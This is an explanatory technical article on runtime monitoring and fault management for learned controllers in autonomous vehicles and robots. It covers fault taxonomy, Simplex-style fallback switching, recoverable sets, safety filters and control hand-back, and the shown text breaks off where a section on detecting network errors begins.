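# Runtime monitoring and fault management for learning-enabled autonomous systems in untrusted environments

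## Faults, learned components and environments that cannot be trusted

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates. The check is done by a monitor, a service that runs beside the component it checks and can raise an alarm or act, for instance by braking or by handing control to something simpler. In vehicles, aircraft and robots, the monitored component is often a learned one, meaning software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Fault management is broader and includes detecting faults, limiting the damage and returning the system to safe operation. Monitors have many names in the literature, including safety kernels, safety bags, checkers, guardian agents and emergency layers, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025).

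Suppose an overturned truck blocks the lane ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road. The car's camera feeds a neural network that lists vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and a planning program steers and brakes according to that list. The training data held thousands of trucks, nearly all upright, and the network does not list this one. A second program reads a laser scanner, which measures distances but does not identify objects. The scanner detects a solid surface 80 metres ahead. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², stopping takes v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres. That leaves the second program 40 metres, or two seconds, to detect the mismatch and start braking.

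### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service, meaning service that does what the system is for. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them. Errors can disappear before they do harm, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

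In the car, the fault is a gap in the training data, which contained hardly any overturned trucks. A camera image of such a truck activates the fault. The error is the missing entry in the object list, and the failure occurs when the car does not brake in time. These labels depend on where one draws the system boundary. If the system is the network alone, it has already failed when it delivers the incomplete list, and that list is an external fault for the planner. Avižienis and colleagues build their whole chain this way, with the failure of one component serving as a fault for the next. A monitor is meant to interrupt the chain before the car itself fails.

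The word "adjudged" matters because one can always look for an earlier cause, and ask why the data lacked such trucks or why the company collected its data on those roads. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, the forerunner of the 2004 paper, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell remark that the concept of a fault is meant to end this regress, and that a developer, a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will end it in different places.

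Documents differ on whether a fault or an error comes first. In the scheme of Avižienis and Laprie, which is dominant in classical engineering, the fault comes first. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 vocabulary, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts, an error may be a human action, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) likewise finds that "error" in the IEEE's software glossary corresponds to "fault" in Avižienis and Laprie's scheme.

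### Why "fault" fits a learned component badly

*The landscape of software failure cause models* defines a fault in ordinary software as a minimal set of deviations from correct code that can trigger an error when the code runs. This definition does not carry over to a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights and nobody has a correct set to compare them with. An engineer could inspect every line of the program that executes the network and find that it does the arithmetic as written, yet the network could still fail to detect a truck.

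It is hard to define correctness for a learned model, according to the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, because people use machine learning when they cannot write down the rule the model should follow. In the book's example of ordinary software, a function that returns the next calendar day has a bug if it gets one date wrong, even if the developers decide not to fix it. For a network that looks for cancer in radiology images, 90 per cent accuracy might be pretty good, and a single wrong answer is no reason to reject the model. Many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), and a model with perfect accuracy usually arouses suspicion because it has probably fitted its training data too closely to do well on new examples.

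Some faults in learned components are ordinary defects that someone can find and repair, such as a mistyped line in the training script. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) lists three sources of bugs: the program code, the framework it runs on, and the data. The overturned truck is a harder case because it raises the question of what the network was required to do.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, holds that a complete specification of the right output for every input is feasible only for trivial applications. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the network must find one, and how many misses in a row the rest of the system can absorb. His substitute is a contract. Let I be the set of possible inputs, M(i) the output of the learned system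 for input i, A the assumptions about the surroundings and G the guarantees that the output must meet. The system is safe if

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Whenever the assumptions hold, the output has to satisfy the guarantees. If G requires the network to report every vehicle within 80 metres, missing the truck breaks the contract. But if A includes the seemingly harmless assumption that vehicles stand on their wheels, an overturned truck falls outside it, and the network fulfils the contract even though the car hits the truck. In the 2004 vocabulary, this is a specification fault, which people may recognise only through its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

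Car makers faced the same problem in their standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers malfunctions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a companion standard, now ISO 21448, covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without a malfunction. ISO 21448 refers to insufficiencies, which certain inputs, called "triggering conditions", expose. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calls a missed object an "output insufficiency". ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for artificial intelligence in cars, treats output insufficiencies as a source of risk separate from systematic errors and random hardware errors.

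The broad sense of "fault" still applies here. A gap in the training data is a cause of an error, which is all the 2004 definition requires, and Burton describes the causal chain for neural networks in the same way. But the usual remedy is less effective. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can often show that the fault is gone, whereas a team that adds a thousand examples of overturned trucks to the training data gets a new network, and some of its other answers may have changed too.

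### Detecting, diagnosing, isolating, recovering

The steps of fault management predate neural networks, and *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* describes them for computers in general. Detection signals within the system that an error is present. In the car, this signal is the mismatch between the laser scan and the object list. Diagnosis identifies the location and type of the cause. The network may have missed something, dirt may cover the camera lens, or the laser beam may have bounced off spray. Isolation excludes the faulty part from further use, for example by making the planner ignore the camera network. Reconfiguration then brings in a spare or divides the work among the remaining parts. In the Simplex architecture, for instance, a simple trusted controller takes over from the complex one.

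In that paper, recovery covers everything after detection, including removing the error. Its three forms are rollback, which returns the system to a saved earlier state, compensation, which uses redundant information to repair the wrong state, and rollforward, which moves to a new state free of detected errors. The scheme was developed for computers that store and transmit data, and is harder to apply to a moving car. Rollback can restore an old object list, but not the car's earlier position. Compensation would mean adding the surface detected by the laser to the object list as an unknown obstacle. Rollforward would mean stopping the car, ideally out of the way of traffic. The steps also cannot always follow the standard order. With two seconds to spare, the car has to brake first, and diagnosis can wait until it has stopped.

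Removing a fault after the system has isolated it usually requires an outside agent, such as a technician or a remote service that reloads the software. Avižienis and colleagues therefore count removal as maintenance.

### Three senses of "untrusted"

The same taxonomy defines trust as accepted dependence. One system trusts another to the extent that it makes no provision for the other's failures, and this trust may be unthinking or even unwilling. A planner that relies only on the camera network therefore trusts it completely, whether or not any engineer decided that it should. The laser check withdraws some of that trust. The word "untrusted" covers three quite different reasons for withdrawing trust.

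The component may be unverified, meaning that nobody has shown that the network behaves acceptably on all the inputs it will meet. It might miss an ordinary parked van on a clear afternoon. Ferreira and colleagues cite a best accuracy of close to 91 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so about one answer in eleven is wrong even when the test images resemble the training images.

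Conditions may be unfamiliar to a system even when no one has tampered with anything. Barmann (2026) reports in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* that on 20 June 2026 a driverless taxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke, and that the company recalled all its autonomous vehicles.

In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, an attacker paints black lines on the road to make a network mistake them for lane markings. Attackers can also falsify the measurements that the monitor itself relies on.

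Real cases mix these problems. For example, someone who wants to cause a collision might leave a trailer across the lane in fog and cover its side with a pattern that makes the network overlook it. The intent is hostile, the fog and the pattern are both unfamiliar to the network, and the attack succeeds because the network has a weakness that verification had not ruled out. Avižienis and colleagues argue more generally that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. They compare a break-in to radiation that gets through poor shielding, but the two differ statistically. A defender can estimate from weather records how often fog occurs, whereas an attacker searches for the rare input that makes the network fail and presents it on purpose. A low failure rate on ordinary roads therefore gives little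 assurance against attack.

### Classes of threat

Ferreira and colleagues classify dangerous inputs more finely for networks that interpret sensor data, distinguishing four classes and splitting shifted conditions into two.

| Threat | What marks the input | Example | Consequence for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar data | Nothing; it resembles the training data | An upright parked van that the network misses | A search for unusual inputs will not find it |
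| Novel object | It belongs to no category that the network knows | A dog on the road, where the training categories include no dogs | The network has no right answer to give, so recovery cannot wait for a better one |
| Shifted conditions: image quality | Familiar content looks different | Snow, fog, darkness, defective pixels | Filtering or a backup sensor may help |
| Shifted conditions: meaning | A familiar category has unfamiliar attributes or surroundings | Winter coats, for a detector with only summer training data; an overturned truck | Filtering and backup sensors do not help |
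| Adversarial input | Someone has altered familiar data on purpose | Black lines painted on the road | It may fool general-purpose monitors as well |

The entry on backup sensors needs a qualification, because a different kind of sensor with a simpler task can still help. A second camera feeding the same network would miss the overturned truck again, but the laser scanner can measure that something solid is there without recognising it as a truck.

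Novel objects and shifted conditions both produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Much research on monitoring aims to flag these. Ferreira and colleagues argue that the category is ambiguous and is the wrong target, because some unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to wrong outputs. They would judge a monitor by whether it catches incorrect predictions, and keep the threat classes as a checklist for testing it. That seems right for safety, since braking for every odd-looking cloud doesn't make a car safer, and failing to detect a van is dangerous even if the van looks ordinary and the afternoon is clear.

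### Why testing leaves a remainder

Engineers could try to find these threats before the car goes on sale instead of relying on a monitor. Established safety engineering does much of its work at that stage, but Rueß (2022), with aircraft autopilots in mind, points out in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that it is meant for deterministic machines in well-defined surroundings, usually with a human operator to fall back on. A driverless car in a city does not fully meet any of these conditions.

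One obstacle to testing a neural network is the number of possible inputs. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each, can take more than 10 to the power of 24,000 forms. Ordinary software also has too many inputs to test exhaustively, but a specification settles whether each tested output is right, and the written logic gives engineers some grounds for extending a result to similar inputs. Networks offer much weaker grounds for doing so. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, superimposed artificial raindrops on pictures for a network with 91 per cent test accuracy. Some drops left the answer unchanged and others made it wrong, and nobody could know beforehand which drops would cause errors. Even rain, which every developer thinks of, has too many variants to test them all.

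A weaker option is to bound the failure rate statistically. If a network fails on a fraction λ of inputs, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−λn) for small λ. This probability falls below 5 per cent when n exceeds about 3/λ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one input in a million fails therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. At ten images a second, one failure in a million is still one every 28 hours of driving. Successive video frames are also far from independent, so three million frames provide much less evidence than three million independent tests.

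The calculation also assumes that the test inputs occur in the same proportions as on the road. Burton doubts that anyone can fully characterise those proportions for a task as complex as driving. Failures also cluster around triggering conditions, so a test set that lacks those conditions will give a failure rate that is too low. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe or unsafe and known or unknown. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard explicitly allows for unknown situations that no training data cover and offers methods to reduce them.

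Waymo, which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis, encountered such situations in service in 2026. It recalled vehicles because they could drive through flooded roads. Within two months, a second recall was reported, over closed highway construction lanes (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). It covered nearly 4,000 vehicles, some of which had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Roadworks and police officers are ordinary parts of driving. Recalls are a form of maintenance, and these came after the cars had already gone wrong on public roads.

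A runtime monitor has a smaller task than a test campaign. In Burton's notation, the campaign has to support a claim about every input i in I, while the monitor only has to assess the current one. It can test whether the assumptions A hold for that input, by checking for fog or a dirty lens, or whether the output plausibly meets the guarantees G. It can also use data that the network never received, such as the laser scan, and act before the error becomes a failure.

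The check is still hard to design. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down a little for moving vehicles. A laser alone cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stops for everything the laser detects is of little use. Camera pixels contain the information, but they have to be interpreted, which is the network's job. They conclude that such a monitor has to examine the network itself, through its inputs, internal activity or outputs. The monitor also has to decide quickly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, recommends measuring missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the drawbacks of each intervention, because detection accuracy alone leaves too much out. In the car example, a monitor that is always right but takes three seconds to decide starts braking 20 metres from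 the truck, when the car needs 40.

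## Switching from the learned controller to a trusted fallback

Detecting the overturned truck helps only if something else can then drive the car. The Simplex architecture therefore runs two controllers side by side. The learned controller, which in this car consists of the camera network and the planner that depends on it, normally drives. The fallback controller is much simpler, and engineers have verified it. It might do no more than brake in a straight line until the car stops. A monitor checks at short intervals whether the learned controller may stay in charge, and a switch sends the selected controller's commands to the brakes and steering.

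### Origins in safe upgrades

Simplex is older than the current use of neural networks in vehicles. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes it as a remedy for factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a bug in a new version could halt everything. Such systems often ran identical copies of a program on several computers and took a majority vote, which made upgrades difficult. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the old ones outvoted them, and if they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the whole system failed. Simplex instead combines programs of different design and lets their outputs differ as long as the machine stays within common safety requirements.

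Lui Sha generalised the idea in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* and later illustrated it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, then check in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The list is always sorted correctly, and usually quickly.

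Unlike the output of a sorting program, a steering or braking command can't be quickly checked for correctness. Sha argues that the monitor only needs to establish that the fallback could still bring the machine under control after the command. The monitor rejects commands that might make this impossible and allows all others, including foolish ones. A learned controller under Simplex may therefore take the wrong exit or drive jerkily, as long as the fallback can still stop the vehicle safely.

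Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable. According to *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed a similar approach for flight control and called it runtime assurance, a term that now covers the whole family of such designs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies Simplex to robots and vehicles controlled by neural networks.

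### Safe, recoverable and permitted

The monitor's decision depends on the state of the system, meaning the quantities that determine how it can move next. For the car approaching the truck, these are mainly the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Simplex relies on three sets of states:

- The safe set S contains all states in which no safety limit is broken. Here that means d > 0, since the car has not hit anything.
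- The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system inside S from then on.
- The permitted set P contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

R has to lie inside S, because no controller can undo a collision that has already happened. It is usually much smaller than S, since a car can be about to crash without having touched anything. P has to lie inside R, because otherwise the learned controller could still be driving when the fallback could no longer prevent a crash. P also has to stop short of the edge of R, as the monitor gets its next chance to intervene only at the next check. (The names vary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call S the "constraint set" and R the "safe set", which can mislead anyone who reads several papers in a row.)

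The first calculation for the truck assumed that the car brakes at once. Suppose now that it has slightly better brakes, which slow it by 6 m/s², but that half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes grip. With a delay t, the distance needed to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s this gives 20 × 0.5 + 400/12 = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. A monitor that switches only when the truck is 35 metres away is therefore too late. At that point the car has not hit anything, so it is still inside S, but it is already outside R. It travels 10 metres before the brakes grip, which leaves 25, and it hits the truck at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 25) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. If the brakes had gripped instantly, the car would have stopped with 1.7 metres to spare.

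The boundary of P depends on how often the monitor checks and how much the learned controller can change the car's position and speed between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². In the worst case, the planner accelerates throughout the interval, so the car travels 2 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s. From that speed it needs 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at 46.5 metres, about 3 metres before the edge of R. If the monitor receives the planner's next command in advance, it can test that command instead of assuming the worst, and take over slightly later.

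R also depends on the fallback. A fallback that could steer into an empty neighbouring lane might save the car at 35 metres, so its recoverable set would be larger. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set that any controller could achieve within the machine's physical limits. A simple fallback is easier to verify, but it covers only part of that set, so the monitor has to interrupt the learned controller earlier.

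### The safety argument and its premises

We can prove by induction that the system is in R at every check, whatever the learned controller does. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states at successive checks. A state belongs to P if every command the learned controller could give keeps the system in S until the next check and leaves it in R at that check.

1. The system starts in R, so the claim holds for x₀.
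2. Suppose it holds for xₖ. If xₖ lies in P, the learned controller stays in charge, and by the definition of P the next state xₖ₊₁ lies in R.
3. If xₖ lies outside P, the fallback takes over. From xₖ it can keep the system in S from then on, so it can also do so from every state it passes through on the way. Hence xₖ₊₁ lies in R again.

The system therefore never leaves S. (In the car example, the state also has to record when the monitor ordered braking, because a car whose brakes already grip needs only v²/(2a) to stop.) The argument does not depend on how the learned controller works or how well engineers have tested it, so they can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. This is a large part of Simplex's appeal for neural networks. The difficulty is in satisfying the argument's other premises, which are a recoverable start and four more.

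The monitor needs accurate information about the machine's state, which Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 to be observable. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) notes that an early Simplex prototype for balancing an upright pendulum could not have kept it from falling if a sensor had been faulty or corrupt. Crenshaw encountered the same problem in a laboratory where remote-controlled cars sometimes collided. After her changes, the camera system reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and gave a confidence level for each position, so that cars could stop when their location was uncertain. Engineers can allow for a known measurement error by enlarging the margin. If the laser may overstate the distance by one metre, the monitor has to switch at 47.5 metres instead of 46.5. No fixed margin is large enough if the truck is missing from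 the data, so Perception Simplex, a later variant, adds a verified backup for obstacle detection.

The fallback has to work from every state in R. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows to 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 metres, and a monitor set for dry roads switches to the fallback 30 metres too late. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, complain that many papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switch, and so skip the hardest part of the work. Physical damage can also invalidate a proof that was once correct, and RSimplex, a variant of Simplex, addresses this problem.

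The check has to be sound, meaning that it never places a state in P that does not belong there. Wrongly leaving a state out of P does not endanger safety, but it reduces availability because the fallback brakes unnecessarily. Designers deliberately accept this second kind of error because exact calculation is rarely possible. The prediction also has to cover everything the surroundings might do before the next check, such as another car pulling into the lane.

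The switch has to act early enough that the half second in the example covers the slowest possible measurement, computation and mechanical response of the brakes. Sha adds that the fallback and the switch need protection from faults in the complex software. Otherwise, a learned controller could disable the fallback by crashing the computer it runs on, even without giving a dangerous command.

### Computing the switching condition

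For a car braking in a straight line, one formula gives the boundary of R. There is no such formula for an aircraft or a robot that turns, slips and has a dozen state variables, so engineers have to approximate the set R. They can do most of this work either before or during operation.

Sets computed in advance usually come from a Lyapunov function V. Like energy, V has a value at every state, and this value falls whenever the fallback acts. The system therefore cannot leave the region where V is below some level c under the fallback, and if this region lies inside S, it can serve as R. At runtime the monitor only has to evaluate V and compare it with c. However, the usual functions give ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and an ellipse inside an irregular safe set leaves out many states from which the fallback would recover. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based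 Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses this by designing the fallback to make its region as large as possible, and by guaranteeing recovery within a deadline instead of merely at some time.

Maderbacher and colleagues start with a precomputed set of states from which the fallback can recover, and enlarge it during operation. Whenever the main controller is about to take the system outside this set, a program tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the new state too. If it succeeds, it adds that state and the states around it to the set. The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car, with models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits and a fallback that steered towards the centre line and stopped. The first lap required many proofs and later laps about 40 each. A proof took up to a second, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 20 metres. On a slower computer,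 the fallback can take over while the proof runs, and the result can be used the next time the car reaches that state.

Other monitors simulate the fallback at every check to confirm that, if it took over now, the system would stay in S and end in a state that is safe indefinitely. That state may be standing still at the roadside for a car, or circling in clear air for an aeroplane. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way. Its fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up, and the monitor compares the predicted path of that manoeuvre with a terrain map. The unverified controller here is a human pilot, but the same method applies to a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before the system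 pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Simulation during operation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, since the monitor only has to update the map or the model. But the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches, and a simulation that checks the path only at separate moments can miss a violation between them. If wind, measurement errors or other uncertainties matter, the monitor has to use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the system could reach instead of a single path. For complicated motion, this can take too long or overestimate the reachable states so much that the monitor keeps intervening unnecessarily.

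### Correcting commands instead of switching

A Simplex switch passes on either the learned controller's command or the fallback's. Safety filters change the command only as much as safety requires. They use a barrier function h, which is positive inside the recoverable region and zero on its boundary. If F(x, u) describes how the state x changes under a command u, the filter chooses the u that is closest to the learned controller's command while satisfying

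∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches the boundary, and not at all at the boundary. The constant γ sets how late the filter intervenes.

If we ignore the delay to keep the algebra short, h = d − v²/(2a) for the car. If u is the acceleration, negative for braking, the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows no acceleration when the truck is 53.3 metres away. It requires braking of at least 3 m/s² at 43.3 metres and the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 metres. If the planner is already braking harder than required, the filter changes nothing. Passengers would feel the car slow gradually, whereas a Simplex switch with the same brakes would leave the planner in control for longer and then brake fully.

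This smoothness has drawbacks. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited brakes and steering is still an open problem, according to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. This is quick and reliable for some machines, but for others it may take too long, or several safety conditions may conflict so that no command satisfies them all, and the guarantee is lost at that moment. A cruder way to avoid abrupt changes is to mix the two controllers' commands in gradually changing proportions, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it.

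### Black-Box Simplex

All these methods need a fallback whose behaviour engineers understand well, or a barrier function, which is about as hard to obtain. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, dispense with the verified fallback. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines that computers control.) Their monitor does not rely on a proof that some controller always works. It checks one concrete recovery plan at a time and keeps the latest plan that passed. Each control cycle has four steps:

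1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A second, equally unverified controller extends it into a full recovery plan, which starts with the proposed command and ends with one that the system can repeat forever.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the system would stay in S throughout and indefinitely afterwards, the plan replaces the stored one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
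4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

In the car, a plan might read "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill and stay there". While the car is far from the truck, each new plan passes, so the car keeps following the learned controller's commands. When the truck is so close that one more step at full speed would make a collision unavoidable, the new plan fails. The car then carries out the rest of the previous plan and brakes to a standstill.

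The safety proof is again an induction, this time on the stored plan. If the plan is safe from the current state, the remainder is safe from the next state after one command is executed. The monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The second controller can therefore be wrong or crash without endangering the system. The proof still assumes that the first plan is safe, the check is sound and the model of the machine is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues consider the last assumption acceptable because conventional control theory needs it too.

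A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but the car would make no progress. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The learned controller keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some way to recover, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, and any shortfall causes unnecessary interventions.

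In one simulation of Black-Box Simplex, twelve robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet all the robots arrived and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. Another simulation used F-16 aircraft flying towards a common centre. The recovery plans came from neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept a safe distance of at least 5,342 feet, whereas Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft come within 1,600 feet of each other and so diverted them much less. With fifteen aircraft,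 the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin was sufficient only because the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that the simulation used to fly them, so real aircraft would need a much larger one.

The safety of a recovery plan also depends on how much of the surroundings the monitor can observe. If the laser scanner has a range of 80 metres, a car at 20 m/s can stop well within the observed road. At 30 m/s it needs 90 metres, so its recovery plan ends on road the scanner has not observed. To keep the guarantee, the monitor has to treat unobserved road as blocked, which limits this car to about 28 m/s, or 101 km/h.

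### Recovery regions that depend on context

The example car needs 43.3 metres to stop on a dry road and 76.7 metres on the wet road. A single recoverable set for both conditions has to be based on the longer distance, so the car would brake on dry roads for obstacles that pose no danger yet. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by preparing a separate set for each range of conditions and combining the relevant ones during operation.

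Their test vehicle is a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of a planned path. Sharper bends make recovery harder, so before operation they divide the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program computes the set of states (positions and headings) from which the fallback returns the robot to a small core region around the path without ever exceeding one metre. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the states that belong to the sets for all of those ranges. When fewer ranges lie ahead, more states remain and the learned controller has more freedom. The monitor can also choose between two fallbacks, a slow one that recovers from more states and a faster one that takes over once the robot is closer to the path.

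The method also assumes that its estimate of what lies ahead stays correct throughout the recovery. Jäger and colleagues estimate curvature from nearby points of the path. If they use many points, the estimate can miss a sharp bend, and if they use few, noise causes needless interventions. For the car, a monitor that misclassified a wet road as dry would be less safe than one with a single cautious limit.

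Their experiments showed that the proof did not carry over directly to a real machine. In an idealised simulation, a monitor that looked one control step ahead, or 50 milliseconds, kept the robot within one metre in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. On the physical robot, the same setting let it stray by as much as 11.44 metres. Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit in seven of nine combinations of fallback and curvature, and looking fifteen steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, did so in all nine. The mathematical model leaves out wheel slip and motor delay, so the researchers used trial and error to find a look-ahead long enough to compensate.

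Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot along an urban test track. The monitor looked twelve steps ahead, and in three runs the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path. They write that the framework "guarantees physical safety" here. The results are encouraging, but three successful runs do not establish a guarantee, and the look-ahead used was between one that had failed and one that had worked.

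The monitor is very fast because most of the calculation happens beforehand. The times below come from different machines and tasks, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Method | Before operation | During operation | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable set extended by new proofs (Maderbacher and colleagues) | About 20 minutes | About 10 ms per switching test; under 1 second per new proof | Simulated racing car |
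| Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood and colleagues) | No recoverable set to compute | About 1.5 ms with uncertain measurements; about 2 ms with disturbances | Seven simulated robots |
| Context-dependent sets (Jäger and colleagues) | About 100 minutes for each fallback setting | 0.028 ms on average; 4.13 ms at worst | Physical robot with a 50 ms control cycle |

The safety argument depends on the worst-case decision time, which in the last row is almost 150 times the average but still less than a tenth of the control cycle. However, this is the longest time observed in about 82,000 decisions, and nobody has proved that a longer one cannot occur.

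### Handing control back

After the fallback has acted, the monitor has to decide when the learned controller may drive again. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the state is back in P. The induction argument allows this, but the car can end up braking and accelerating repeatedly. In the example, the monitor takes over 46.5 metres from the truck and brakes. Slower cars need less room, so by the time the speed has dropped to about 4.6 m/s, with 5 metres left, the state is in P again. The network still does not list the truck, so the planner accelerates. At the next check the monitor brakes again, and the car approaches the truck in jerks. The car never hits the truck, but the repeated braking wears out the brakes and frightens the passengers.

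Maderbacher and colleagues observed such rapid alternation, often called chattering, in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The main controller always let in water at the same high rate, and once the tanks were nearly full, control switched back and forth between it and the fallback, which kept closing the valve.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The monitor might take over at 46.5 metres but hand back control only when the car has 15 metres more than it needs. Jäger and colleagues return control once the robot has reached the core region around the path, and can tighten the condition further by shrinking that region. In their simulations, shrinking it made no systematic difference, probably because the core region already lay well inside the recoverable set. Other systems latch, so the fallback keeps control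 until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator giving approval. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain and then returns control to the pilot.

A safety filter never takes control away from the learned controller entirely, so control never has to be handed back. Researchers disagree on whether filters also prevent chattering. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate it because the corrected command changes smoothly with the state. Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the main weaknesses of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the safety condition on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, because the mathematical solution is smooth, but noisy sensors, discrete control steps or several competing conditions can disrupt that smoothness in a real machine.

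Hysteresis and filters both respond to the state of the vehicle, which can improve while the cause of the problem remains. Auto GCAS can safely return control once the ground is no longer in the aircraft's path. The car may have stopped well short of the truck, but its network still does not detect the truck. A sensible release condition would also require that the truck has appeared in the object list or that the lane is clear. Neural Simplex, another variant, retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in control.

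## Detecting when the learned component is wrong

The stopping distances above help only if the monitor detects the truck. If it takes its distances from the camera network's object list, which omits the truck, it will not brake. Engineers therefore need monitors that can detect errors in the list without a correct list for comparison. These monitors look for signs of an error in the input image, the network's internal activity, its output, or data from other sensors. Most compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

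### The input

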